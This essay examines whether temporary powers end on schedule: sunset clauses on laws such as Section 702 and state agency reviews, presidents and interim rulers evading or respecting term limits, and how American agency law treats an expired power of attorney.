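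By late November 2026 Congress had still not renewed Section 702. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta 2026) describes a plan to put the renewal in the annual defense bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

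If nobody acts by March, the government will generally have to persuade the intelligence court that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary," to authorize surveillance that the lapse would otherwise end. Such an order might be lawful for some surveillance, since not all of it depends on Section 702, but using one to replace powers Congress had let expire would evade the sunset clause.

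### Laws that did lapse

The assault weapons ban expired on September 13, 2004. That March, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it because of the amendment, and the Senate rejected the bill 90 to 8. The House never voted on a renewal. President George W. Bush had said he would sign one, and polls found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted the ban to continue.

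The ban lapsed because House Republican leaders opposed it and did not have to hold a vote. A 2004 study for the Justice Department had concluded that the ban's effects on gun violence, if Congress renewed it, were likely to be "small at best." One could therefore argue that the sunset clause worked by removing a largely ineffective law, but there is little sign that the study persuaded anyone.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed again on March 15, 2020, along with two other surveillance powers. One let investigators follow a suspect who kept changing phones. The other, which the government said it had never used, covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. The House and the Senate each passed a renewal but could not agree on one version, and Trump threatened a veto. Congress has not restored the powers, but as with Section 702, the government could still use them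 in investigations that had already begun.

In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. The Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep them, and chose to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. Members had to keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so they couldn't vote against one without risking the loss of sick-pay rules and other help. Ministers dropped some powers early, and Parliament later made a few permanent, such as wider use of video hearings in court. The act was only partly responsible for the return to normal life, because England's lockdowns relied mostly on a 1984 public health law that has no end date.

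The law on independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior American officials, is probably the best example of a sunset clause working as Hamilton and Madison hoped. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, and revised it at each renewal. It lapsed in 1992, when Republicans were angry about the long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Congress brought it back in 1994. It lapsed again in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of Bill Clinton, because almost nobody in either party wanted to renew it. By then both parties had seen the law used against them, so they knew more about its effects than they had in 1978.

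### Putting agencies under review

In Texas, an agency facing its sunset date first evaluates itself. The staff of a legislative commission then study the agency's costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Texas has abolished roughly forty agencies outright this way since 1977, and merged or reorganized more.

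A table published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, shows that 33 states had some kind of sunset review in 2010. Ten reviewed agencies of every kind, while others reviewed only licensing boards and regulators, or agencies the legislature picked. Florida repealed its law in 2011. Several other states had already given theirs up or replaced them with ordinary audits.

In the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Brian Baugus and Feler Bose see sunset review as a bargaining tool and argue that the number of agencies a state closes isn't the best measure of it. An agency that needs the legislature's vote to survive has a reason to listen to legislators, who otherwise compete for influence with the governor and interest groups. On this view, a review could have a large effect without closing anything, but the extra influence might go to whichever lobbyists have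 the legislators' attention.

A governor can get around a lapse, as happened in Texas in 2019. The legislature failed to pass a bill on the State Board of Plumbing Examiners, which licenses plumbers, so the board was due to shut down. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open until 2021 with an executive order, using emergency powers he had invoked over Hurricane Harvey, which hit in 2017. He said Texas needed qualified plumbers for the rebuilding. The legislature later renewed the board.

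Research on whether state reviews improve government has mostly been discouraging. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports that earlier studies found no gain in efficiency, and no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and states with fewer. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, but this doesn't show whether the states lost bad rules or useful ones.

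Quandt and Jones (Journal of Regulatory Economics, 2025) looked for an effect of sunset laws on whole state economies, using data going back to 1963. They first compared changes in output per person between states that adopted sunset laws and similar states that had not, and estimated that the laws raised output by $14,000 per person, or 59.8 percent. They then compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose economies had followed the same path before the law. With this method, the only reliable result was for Tennessee, where the gain was about $3,000 per person.

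The larger estimate is not believable. Even *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary Quandt wrote for the Archbridge Institute, which favors such laws, gives a much lower figure of 27 percent within ten years. That would still mean about 2.4 percent of extra growth every year, more than the American economy normally achieves per person from all causes. The summary also reports that the effect shrinks when the comparison states are better matched, and that some groups of states show losses. States that passed sunset laws in the late 1970s may have grown for other reasons, such as the oil Alaska began pumping through its new pipeline in 1977. The Tennessee result is more plausible, but a single state is weak support for a general claim.

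In April 2025, an executive order told several federal agencies to add end dates to energy rules. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing rules were to expire after one year and new ones after at most five, but that an agency could extend a rule as often as it liked, for up to five years at a time, after asking for public comments. The agency that wrote a rule therefore also decides whether to keep it, whereas in Texas the legislature decides whether an agency survives.

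### What a high renewal rate shows

Suppose 100 laws reach their end dates and ten of them are bad. A careful legislature renews the 90 good ones. A careless one also renews 90, but the ten that lapse are the ones nobody got around to renewing, and on average only one of those is bad. Both renew 90 percent of their laws, but the careless one keeps an average of nine bad ones.

Telling them apart requires knowing which laws lapsed and why. If a legislature reviews expiring laws carefully, those with poor results should lapse more often than those with good ones. It should also change many of the laws it keeps, as Congress did with Section 702 in 2024, though a long list of small changes can hide that the main power is the same. And it should have evidence of how the laws worked. In a 2018 study of temporary laws, the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov found that legislatures often fail to use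 them as experiments, although that is one of the main arguments for having them.

Comparing temporary laws with permanent ones on similar subjects would also help. If a legislature repeals 2 percent of its permanent laws within ten years and lets 10 percent of its temporary ones lapse, the end date has probably made a difference, even though 90 percent of the temporary laws survive. A fair comparison is hard, because legislators tend to put end dates on the laws they are least sure about, and those would be more likely to disappear anyway.

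Accidental lapses also show whether anyone misses the law. Congress restored Section 215 within two days when it lapsed in 2015, but had still not restored it more than six years after it lapsed again in 2020, although officials had called it essential at every renewal. Either the provision had become less useful after 2015, or Congress had made some of the earlier renewals more out of caution than need.

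## Do presidents and provisional rulers leave when their terms end?

Most presidents leave office when they reach their term limit. Since 2000 about a third have tried to stay, and about two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. Military rulers who promise to hand over power by a certain date do so on time less often, judging by recent coups in Africa. But civilian interim governments in Bangladesh and Nepal held elections and left.

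Unlike an expiring law, a president can campaign for an extension and appoint the judges and officials who will decide whether to grant it.

### How often presidents try to stay

A 2020 survey by Versteeg and colleagues covered every country that had limited presidential terms at any point since 2000, except a few very small or unusual ones. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. Presidents or their allies tried to get around the limit 60 times and succeeded 40 times. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached their limit tried to stay.

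Sixty is about a quarter of 234, but the one-third figure covers only presidents who reached the end of their last term. The 234 presumably include some who lost an election, died or fell from power first. McKie similarly found, in *Comparative Continuismo*, that 30 percent of 207 presidents in developing democracies tried to get around their limits, and 70 percent stepped down.

Failed attempts to stay in office are hard to count, because a president can drop the idea before taking any formal step. Versteeg and colleagues included an informal proposal if the president took concrete steps and the plan caused serious public conflict. They counted Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew a bill the day before it was due in parliament, but not Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, whose supporters suggested a third term that she never publicly backed.

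In the longer record that Ginsburg and colleagues compiled, 89 leaders tried to stay past the end of their terms, and 80 percent succeeded. The success rate since 2000 is lower, at 67 percent, but the older record probably misses more failed attempts. Leaders who took office in a democracy overstayed far less often (15 of 160, or 9 percent) than those who took office elsewhere (56 of 192, or 29 percent).

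In 46 of the 60 attempts to stay in office since 2000, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Such leaders often rely on elections, courts and a constitution to justify their rule, which may be why Versteeg and colleagues found that leaders evaded term limits but did not openly violate them.

However, the survey's standard for respecting a constitution is loose enough to include a case very close to an open breach. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja of Niger planned a referendum to give himself three more years, although the constitution prohibited amending the term limit. When the constitutional court ruled against him, he dismissed the judges and governed by decree without the parliamentary approval he needed. He won the referendum, which the opposition boycotted, and soldiers overthrew him six months later.

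### Five ways around a term limit

The table shows the main method in each of the 60 attempts. Some presidents combined two.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Paul Biya, Cameroon, 2008 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Omar al-Bashir, Sudan, 2005 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua, 2009 |
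| Choose a successor one can control | 6 | 2 | Vladimir Putin, Russia, 2008 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | José Eduardo dos Santos, Angola, from 2002 |

Amending the constitution is the most popular method because it gives the president a clear legal right to stay. It is also risky, since it usually takes more than a simple majority and gives opponents time to organize. Presidents who tried to abolish the limit succeeded in all 16 cases, but those who asked for one more term failed in 11 of 15. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that only very powerful presidents dare to try abolishing it.

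The perfect success rate for abolishing term limits depends partly on how attempts are counted. In Malawi, an amendment to abolish the limit fell three votes short in July 2002. President Bakili Muluzi's allies then proposed a single extra term, which also failed. If the first proposal were counted separately, 16 of 17 attempts at abolition would have succeeded.

An amendment can also make an exception for one person. Rwanda's 2015 amendment limited future presidents to two five-year terms, but let Paul Kagame serve another seven years first and then two terms under the new rule, so he could stay until 2034.

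A president can argue that terms served before a new constitution do not count. The dispute is then about when to start counting, as it was with Caesar's command in Gaul. Bashir took power in Sudan in 1989. The constitutions of 1998 and 2005 both allowed two five-year terms, and under the 2005 constitution he counted his terms from the 2010 election, when he had already ruled for 21 years.

All five presidents who mainly used this method won the legal argument, and four stayed in office. Senegal's constitutional court let the fifth, Abdoulaye Wade, run for a third term in 2012, but he lost to Macky Sall. The method is also hard to plan, because a president may lose control of the assembly that writes the new constitution. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, and it introduced the country's first presidential term limit.

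A departing president who hopes to keep control through a successor may fail to get that person into office. In 2002 Daniel arap Moi of Kenya picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided." Senior members of Moi's party left in protest, joined the opposition and won the election. In Guatemala, the constitution barred close relatives of the president from running, so President Álvaro Colom's wife divorced him in 2011 in order to run. The courts still kept her off the ballot.

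One of the two successes is Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan, who handed power to his son in 2003 and died within two months. Putin is therefore the only president in the survey who clearly governed through a successor for years, and Russia's constitution allowed him to return after one term out of office.

A president who wants to delay an election needs a crisis serious enough to serve as an excuse. Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo was due to leave office in December 2016 and stayed until January 2019. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola delayed elections for a decade after a long civil war, then used a new constitution to restart the count of his terms.

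### Courts usually helped the president

Judges have removed American prosecutors who served too long, but constitutional courts rarely do the same to presidents. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30 percent of successful evasions of term limits. Only one court in their survey stopped a president from staying in office.

In 2005, Colombia's constitutional court allowed an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term, which he won. His allies then planned a referendum on allowing a third, but the court blocked it in February 2010. Seven of the nine judges found procedural faults. Five also held that a third term would amount to replacing the constitution, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Uribe stepped down, although some polls put his approval as high as 90 percent.

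Nicaragua's judges, by contrast, ruled against the term limit. They reasoned that the constitution's values outranked its specific rules, and that the limit, added in 1995, conflicted with the equal right to take part in politics in the original 1987 text. They also said the limit would cause Ortega's "political death." By their reasoning, almost any restriction on who can hold office would be unconstitutional.

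Burundi's constitution allowed presidents two terms won by "universal direct suffrage." Parliament had chosen Pierre Nkurunziza for his first term, and in 2015 the court accepted the argument that this term did not count toward the limit. The court's vice president had fled the country shortly before the ruling, citing death threats.

A stricter term limit will not last if judges are willing to remove it. The Honduran constitution barred from office anyone who even proposed changing its one-term limit. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya on suspicion that he wanted to change it. Less than six years later, the supreme court abolished the limit.

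Gedan's *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* describes how courts in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua used human rights arguments against term limits. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the argument behind these rulings, advising that unlimited re-election is not a human right. This gave opponents of unlimited re-election a stronger legal argument. Bolivia's constitutional court adopted it in 2023, four years after protests and pressure from the army had forced Evo Morales out. But El Salvador's judges let their president run again less than a month after the Inter-American Court published its opinion.

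A more recent case from Senegal suggests that courts can sometimes do better. In February 2024, Macky Sall, who had campaigned against Wade's third term, postponed the election of his successor by ten months. Within two weeks, the constitutional council ruled the delay unlawful. The country voted in March, and Sall left office on the day his term ended. But he was not a candidate, so the ruling did not require him to give up another full term.

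### When crowds stopped them

Of the 15 failed amendments in the survey, 12 met unexpected public resistance. Four of the presidents behind those 12 backed down quickly, while eight kept trying. In two others, in Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him, and the remaining case was Colombia.

Paraguay's constitution allows a president only one five-year term. In 2017 President Horacio Cartes had the votes to change that, partly because two former presidents also wanted to run again. When the Senate approved the amendment, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died in the unrest. The Catholic Church also opposed the plan. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he was giving up on another term.

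Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when he tried to extend his time in office again in 2014. Some of his allies had already left to form their own party. Tens of thousands of people protested, some of them burned down the parliament, and the army then forced him to resign.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should put more effort into mass protest than lawsuits. A term limit gives a divided opposition something simple to agree on. Opponents also benefit because people in an authoritarian country often hide their views, so a president may not know how unpopular he is until he tries to stay.

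But the figure of 12 out of 15 measures how often protest accompanied failed attempts, not how often protest works. If people also protested against 12 of the 25 amendments that passed, protesters won half the time. They certainly lost in some cases. Biya's amendment passed in Cameroon after his forces killed dozens of people in riots, and Nkurunziza survived both protests and an attempted coup.

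The survey also cannot show how many presidents wanted to stay but did not try. Some of those who left on time had probably considered the rules and the likely reaction and decided that trying was hopeless, but a term limit that deters people in this way leaves little evidence.

### The democratic case against term limits

Voters can remove a bad president at the next election, so a term limit matters only when it stops them from keeping one they would re-elect. David Hume objected in 1752 that forced rotation would throw out people "of whatever ability." A president who cannot run again also has less reason to care what voters think. Gouverneur Morris, one of the drafters of the American constitution, feared that such a president would use the time in office to get rich.

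A common argument for term limits is that presidents have an unfair advantage in elections because of their fame and their control of the government. Ginsburg and colleagues use an example to show that a limit may overcorrect for this. Suppose that being in office is worth 10 percentage points, and that changing the limit takes two-thirds of the vote in a referendum. A president with 62 percent support would still win fairly with 52 percent if the advantage were removed, but cannot run again because 62 percent is less than two-thirds. A president with 70 percent support can change the rule and stay.

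In the example, a threshold of 60 percent would exactly cancel the advantage, and anything higher would also keep out some presidents who deserved to win. Nobody knows the right threshold in practice, because the advantage varies between countries.

The argument is weakest where a president controls the news or punishes critics. A threshold can correct for a 10-point advantage, but it doesn't help if people are afraid to vote no. Rwanda easily met its high legal threshold. Officials reported that 98.9 percent of voters had approved Kagame's amendment, but that result is weak evidence of what Rwandans would have chosen in an open contest.

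Ginsburg and colleagues found that leaders who amended the constitution to stay in office typically stayed about four extra years, those who replaced it about six, and those who suspended it about ten. Of the 71 overstayers, 20 (28 percent) lost power through coups or other irregular means, compared with 7 percent of leaders who served their full time and left.

### Does one evasion lead to another?

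Since 1860, almost every Latin American country has had a president who overstayed. Elkins argues that one overstay makes another more likely, because a president who replaces or bends the constitution to stay leaves the country with a newer or less respected one. Citizens know a new constitution less well and are less attached to it, so the next president can break it more easily.

Elkins tested the first half of this cycle by comparing 1,898 leaders around the world from 1875 to 2006. Leaders who overstayed their terms had about four times the odds of having presided over a new constitution, even after accounting for time in office. His estimates imply that a leader with ten years in power had about a 59 percent chance of having done so if he had overstayed, and a 25 percent chance if he had not.

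The link between new constitutions and overstaying is weaker evidence than it seems. Writing a new constitution is one way to overstay, so the link exists partly by definition. A dictator who takes control of the whole state may also write a new constitution and overstay for the same reason.

The second half of the cycle has less support. Elkins found that overstaying was more common in countries that had replaced their constitutions often, but he calls the relationship modest. As of 2002, the United States had averaged 0.004 new constitutions a year over its history, and Haiti had averaged 0.11. He estimates that going from the US rate to Haiti's would raise the odds of an overstay by only about 28 percent.

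Countries can also break the pattern. In Costa Rica, mass protests stopped President Bernardo Soto from staying on in 1889, and only one president has overstayed since. The Philippines has resisted several attempts to extend presidential terms since a popular uprising removed Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. Venezuela, by contrast, respected its term limits for decades after democracy returned in 1959, until Hugo Chávez replaced the constitution in 1999 and won a referendum to abolish the limit in 2009.

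### El Salvador abolishes its limit

El Salvador's constitution used to forbid a president from serving two terms in a row. In May 2021 a new legislature loyal to President Nayib Bukele dismissed and replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. That September the new judges ruled that he could run again if he stepped aside six months before the next term began. He took leave and won the 2024 election with about 85 percent of the vote.

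On July 31, 2025, the legislature abolished the limit by 57 votes to 3. It also lengthened terms from five years to six, ended runoff elections, and moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027. Deputies had introduced the proposal that same day.

Until that January, one legislature had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it, so voters could intervene at the election in between. Bukele's allies first used this procedure to change the rule itself, letting a single legislature amend the constitution with three-quarters of the votes. They could then abolish the term limit in an afternoon. If term limits are defaults that only broad and lasting support can overcome, the delay between the two votes was an important part of the safeguard.

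Bukele replied to his critics that most rich countries let their head of government run for re-election indefinitely. Many parliamentary systems do, but their parliaments can usually dismiss a prime minister at any time. El Salvador's president now has six secure years between elections, and the courts and legislature are unlikely to restrain him in that time.

Bukele has a strong democratic case for another term. Independent polls have found very high support for him, mostly because crime has fallen so far, and he would probably have won a fair referendum on staying. But Salvadorans may later change their minds, and by then his government will have had even longer to shape the courts, the electoral authorities and the press.

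### A third term for Trump?

The Twenty-Second Amendment to the United States Constitution bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice." Donald Trump won his second election in 2024, so his last term ends in January 2029. In March 2025 he told NBC News that he was not joking about a third term and that there were ways to get one.

A constitutional amendment allowing a third term has no realistic prospect of passing. It would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states could block it. In January 2025 Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed an amendment that would allow a third term only for a president who had not served two consecutive terms, which would include Trump but exclude Barack Obama.

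The other idea is to become president without winning a presidential election. Versteeg and colleagues describe an argument by the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar that someone could hold power for up to sixteen years by trading places with the vice president. Trump would run for vice president in 2028, and the newly elected president would then resign. This relies on the word "elected," since the amendment does not expressly bar a two-term president from serving again.

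The Twelfth Amendment probably prevents Trump from being elected vice president and then taking over from a president who steps down, because it bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" to be president from the vice presidency. Supporters of the plan argue that he would be ineligible only to be elected president, not to serve. No court has decided the question. Even if they were right, the plan would depend on a newly elected president giving up the job, and leaders who relied on a successor they expected to control have failed more often than they succeeded.

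In October 2025 Trump dismissed the vice-presidential plan as "too cute" and said it was pretty clear that he was not allowed to run. His remarks alone would not count as an attempt under the 2020 survey's standards.

### Rulers who set their own end date

An elected president has a limit that someone else set. Soldiers who seize power usually announce their own limit and then decide whether to keep to it. Interim civilian governments also often choose when they will leave.

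| Country and interim ruler | Took power | Promised end of interim rule | What happened | Did the ruler stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, Assimi Goïta | August 2020 | February 2022, then March 2024 | No presidential election by either date | No election |
| Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré | September 2022 | July 2024 | Extended to July 2029 | No election |
| Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya | September 2021 | December 2024 | Election in December 2025 | Yes, and won |
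| Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema | August 2023 | August 2025 | Election in April 2025 | Yes, and won |
| Bangladesh, Muhammad Yunus | August 2024 | Between late 2025 and mid-2026 | Election in February 2026 | No |
| Nepal, Sushila Karki | September 2025 | Election on March 5, 2026 | Election on March 5, 2026 | No |

Mali's junta first accepted an 18-month transition under a civilian president. Goïta overthrew that president in May 2021 and took the job himself. When the junta then proposed to stay for up to five more years, the regional bloc ECOWAS imposed heavy economic sanctions. It lifted them in July 2022 in return for the junta's promise to finish the transition by March 2024. The junta missed that date too. In July 2025 a legislature it had appointed gave Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election.

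The ECOWAS sanctions produced a promise, but the bloc gave up its leverage long before the promise was due. In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, which made new pressure from it less effective.

In Burkina Faso, Traoré inherited the July 2024 deadline from the officer he overthrew, and said he would respect it. A national meeting in May 2024 gave him another five years. He argues that the country cannot vote while jihadist groups control much of its territory. This is a serious problem, since an election that excludes whole regions might not settle who should govern. But Mali held presidential elections in 2013 and 2018 despite its own insurgency, and an end date five years away gives the government little reason to restore the conditions for a vote.

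Guinea's transitional charter barred its military ruler, Mamady Doumbouya, from running in the election that would end military rule, and he had promised not to run. In September 2025 voters approved a new constitution without the ban. Three months later he won the presidency with about 87 percent of the vote, while the best-known opposition leaders were in exile or unable to run. Doumbouya had come to power by overthrowing Alpha Condé, who had himself used a new constitution to get a third term.

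Gabon's junta met its deadline, holding the election four months early, but its leader, Oligui, stayed in power. He had said he would return power to civilians, but he left the army, ran and won with about 95 percent of the vote. The charter barred members of the interim government from running but did not clearly mention him.

Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, became head of Bangladesh's interim government after protests drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. In December 2024 he said elections would take place between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. They took place on February 12, 2026, though Hasina's party could not take part. Tarique Rahman, the winning party's leader, became prime minister five days later.

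Yunus kept his own promise but missed the deadline in Bangladesh's constitution, which requires an election within 90 days after parliament is dissolved. He governed for a year and a half. An earlier, army-backed interim government also overran the 90 days, governing from January 2007 to the end of 2008, but it too left after an election.

In Nepal, Sushila Karki, a retired chief justice, took over after young protesters brought down the government, with an election set for less than six months later. The election took place on schedule, and Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, succeeded her later that month.

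The two civilians were in a different position from the military rulers. Neither had a party or an army, and the established parties wanted an early vote. People had chosen them partly because they did not seem to want a political career. Their example therefore does not show that the same promise would have restrained Goïta or Traoré.

Burkina Faso once completed a handover from a provisional ruler to an elected government. After President Blaise Compaoré fell in 2014, an interim government under Michel Kafando, a retired diplomat, had a year to organize elections in which he could not stand. Soldiers loyal to Compaoré seized power shortly before the vote, but protests and the rest of the army forced them out within about a week. The election took place seven weeks late, and Kafando then left office.

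### Pinochet loses his own vote

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973. His government's 1980 constitution gave him an eight-year term as president from March 1981. Before that term ended, the commanders of the armed forces would name a single candidate for the next eight-year term, whom voters would accept or reject. The commanders chose Pinochet. He would stay until 1997 if he won, but if he lost he would remain for one more year, and Chile would then hold an open election.

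On October 5, 1988, about 56 percent voted no. Pinochet had reasonably expected to win, since his government had dominated television for years and had won a constitutional referendum in 1980. That referendum had no electoral register, but in 1985 the constitutional court, which the regime had set up, ruled that the 1988 vote needed a proper electoral tribunal. The opposition registered supporters and ran its own count on the night, so the government could not easily invent a result.

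The government was slow to release the figures. Late that evening the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the "no" side seemed to have won. According to later accounts, Pinochet asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused.

Unlike Mali's junta, Chile's regime had specified in its constitution what would happen if its leader lost the plebiscite. Pinochet's opponents therefore did not have to negotiate a departure date, and his fellow commanders could obey the constitution without immediately handing power to the opposition. The commanders also had an interest in preserving the constitution because it protected the armed forces and their allies.

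Patricio Aylwin won the presidential election of December 1989, and Pinochet handed over the office on March 11, 1990. He kept command of the army for another eight years, as the constitution allowed, and then became a senator for life.

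## What happens when a power of attorney expires?

When a power of attorney expires, the agent loses the right to act but may still be able to bind the person who signed it. Everyone in Chile knew when Pinochet's term ended, but a house buyer may not know that the seller's brother lost his authority to sell three days ago. American law often protects such a buyer.

### Actual and apparent authority

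The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules from a summary of case law that American courts often follow. In agency, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent accepts. When the agent signs a contract within his authority, it binds the principal as if she had signed it herself.

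An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has told him, that she wants him to do what he is doing. He has apparent authority if an outsider, such as a buyer, reasonably believes he is authorized because of something the principal said or did. An agent usually has both, but if his actual authority ends and nobody tells the buyer, he may keep his apparent authority. It lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

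Apparent authority can never arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent," according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*. Riker Danzig's *NJ Appellate Division Contrasts Apparent Versus Actual Authority* (2025) describes a dispute over the sale of a Jersey City property. The buyer's claim of apparent authority failed because he didn't know that the real owner existed until after he had signed the contract, so she could not have led him to believe that anyone was acting for her.

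### How authority ends

The sister in the earlier example can set a date or a task that ends her brother's power, but she can also revoke it at any time, even if she has promised not to, and he can resign. A revocation takes effect once he has notice of it. His authority ends immediately if he dies, but if she dies, it ends only when he learns of her death.

An agent's authority, unlike a president's, also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. If the sister wrote in April that she had lost her job abroad and was coming home to live in the house, her brother could not sell it in May, even though the power of attorney ran until June 30.

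Many of the details come from the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law written by NCCUSL, a national conference of state-appointed lawyers. More than half of the states had adopted some form of it by 2018, according to Rogers's *Rethinking Powers of Attorney in Real Estate Transactions* (2018). Ohio's statute sets no time limit of its own. In British Columbia, however, a power of attorney stops being valid for dealings in land after three years unless it is designed to survive incapacity or excludes the rule, according to *Powers of Attorney a Minefield for Realtors*, a guide from BCREA, the province's real estate association.

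Signing a new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless the new one says so. A woman who replaces her brother with a cousin as her agent could end up with two people who can sell her house. The drafters wanted to keep people from revoking a power by accident, for example when someone with a general agent appoints another just to sign the papers for one out-of-town sale.

### Durable and springing powers

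Under the old common law, a power of attorney ended when the grantor lost the capacity to manage her affairs, which was often when she most needed it. Her family might then have to ask a court to appoint a guardian. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* (2023), American model legislation took up powers of attorney in 1969 as an inexpensive option for people who owned too little to justify setting up a trust.

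A durable power survives the grantor's incapacity. Earlier model law made a power durable only if the document said so, but the 2006 act makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise.

A date limit can cause trouble in a durable power. If a stroke leaves the sister incapacitated in May, her brother's authority still ends on June 30, and she can no longer renew it. Without the date, he could keep paying her bills, but she couldn't revoke his authority while incapacitated if he started stealing from her, so a court would have to stop him. Under the earlier model law, a court-appointed guardian could revoke the power, but under the 2006 act the agent keeps his authority unless the court limits or ends it.

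A springing power takes effect when an event occurs, usually the grantor's incapacity. As with the 60-day clock on wars, somebody has to decide whether the event has happened. The grantor can name that person in advance, and can choose the agent. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist can certify that she is impaired, and a lawyer, judge or suitable official can certify that she is missing, detained or unable to return to the country.

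The drafters thought that anyone trustworthy enough to hold a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one, but many clients disagree. In a survey of lawyers for the drafting project, 61 percent said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent said their clients preferred springing ones. Clients who prefer springing powers perhaps do so because they hope they will never need an agent.

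### A power the grantor can't revoke

A lender who holds a power of attorney as security for a loan needs to know that the borrower can't revoke it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and offered a mortgage on his interest in two ships, the *Nereus* and the *Industry*. On a lawyer's advice, they instead used a power of attorney that let Hunt sell Rousmanier's interest. Rousmanier died with the debt unpaid.

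Chief Justice John Marshall held that Rousmanier could not have revoked the power during his life, because he had given it in return for the loan. But the power ended when Rousmanier died, because Hunt had to sign any sale in Rousmanier's name, and Marshall thought it absurd to sell a ship in a dead man's name. The power would have survived only if Hunt had also held "an interest in the thing itself," since he could then have sold the ship in his own name.

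The modern Restatement is more favorable to lenders. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a power that secures a debt survives the borrower's death as long as the debt does, and ends when the debt is paid off. This task limit protects the lender, because the borrower can't take back the power until the lender has been paid.

### The house sold three days late

Suppose the sister's notarized power of attorney has no end date, because she set the June 30 limit in a separate letter to her brother. On July 3 he signs a contract to sell her house for $370,000, although it is worth $400,000. The buyer has seen only a photocopy of the power of attorney and knows nothing about the letter.

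The brother had no actual authority on July 3, but he probably still had apparent authority. The sister had signed a document with no end date and given it to him to show to buyers. If the buyer reasonably believed the brother still had authority, the contract binds her.

The uniform act also favors the buyer. Someone who accepts a notarized power in good faith, without actual knowledge that the agent's authority has ended, can treat it as still in force. It generally doesn't matter that he saw only a photocopy, because the act gives a copy the same effect as the original. (An office that records deeds may still insist on the original.)

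The sister would have to recover her loss from her brother. He had a duty to act only within his actual authority, and under the uniform act he must restore her property to the value it would have had if he had obeyed, which here is $30,000. If he has no money, she bears the loss.

The drafters deliberately put this risk on the grantor. In their survey, 63 percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. If banks and buyers had to investigate every agent, more of them would refuse, and more families would need a court-appointed guardian. The sister also chose her brother and knew about the deadline, so she could have prevented the problem more easily than a stranger could. But that argument is much weaker if she has lost capacity and can no longer supervise him.

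### When the buyer should have known

If the power of attorney itself states that it ends on June 30, a buyer who signs on July 3 can hardly claim to have reasonably believed it was still in force. Under the Restatement, the contract would not bind the sister unless she had given the buyer some other reason to trust her brother's authority, for example by telling him on July 1 that her brother was still handling the sale.

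The uniform act is less clear on this point, because protection depends on what the buyer actually knew, and the act defines good faith as "honesty in fact." A buyer who skimmed the copy and missed the date could argue that he was careless but honest. The better reading is probably that anyone who relies on a document has to accept its terms, and this power of attorney gave the brother no authority to sell in July. Rogers has called for legislation to clarify how the act applies to real estate.

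A buyer has less protection if the power of attorney was never valid than if it was valid and then expired. In cases where the power lacked a proper notary's certificate, New York courts (2025) have held that a document signed under an invalid power "is void and conveys nothing." If the power has expired, New York's *General Obligations Law Section 5-1511* protects outsiders who act in good faith and without actual notice that it has ended.

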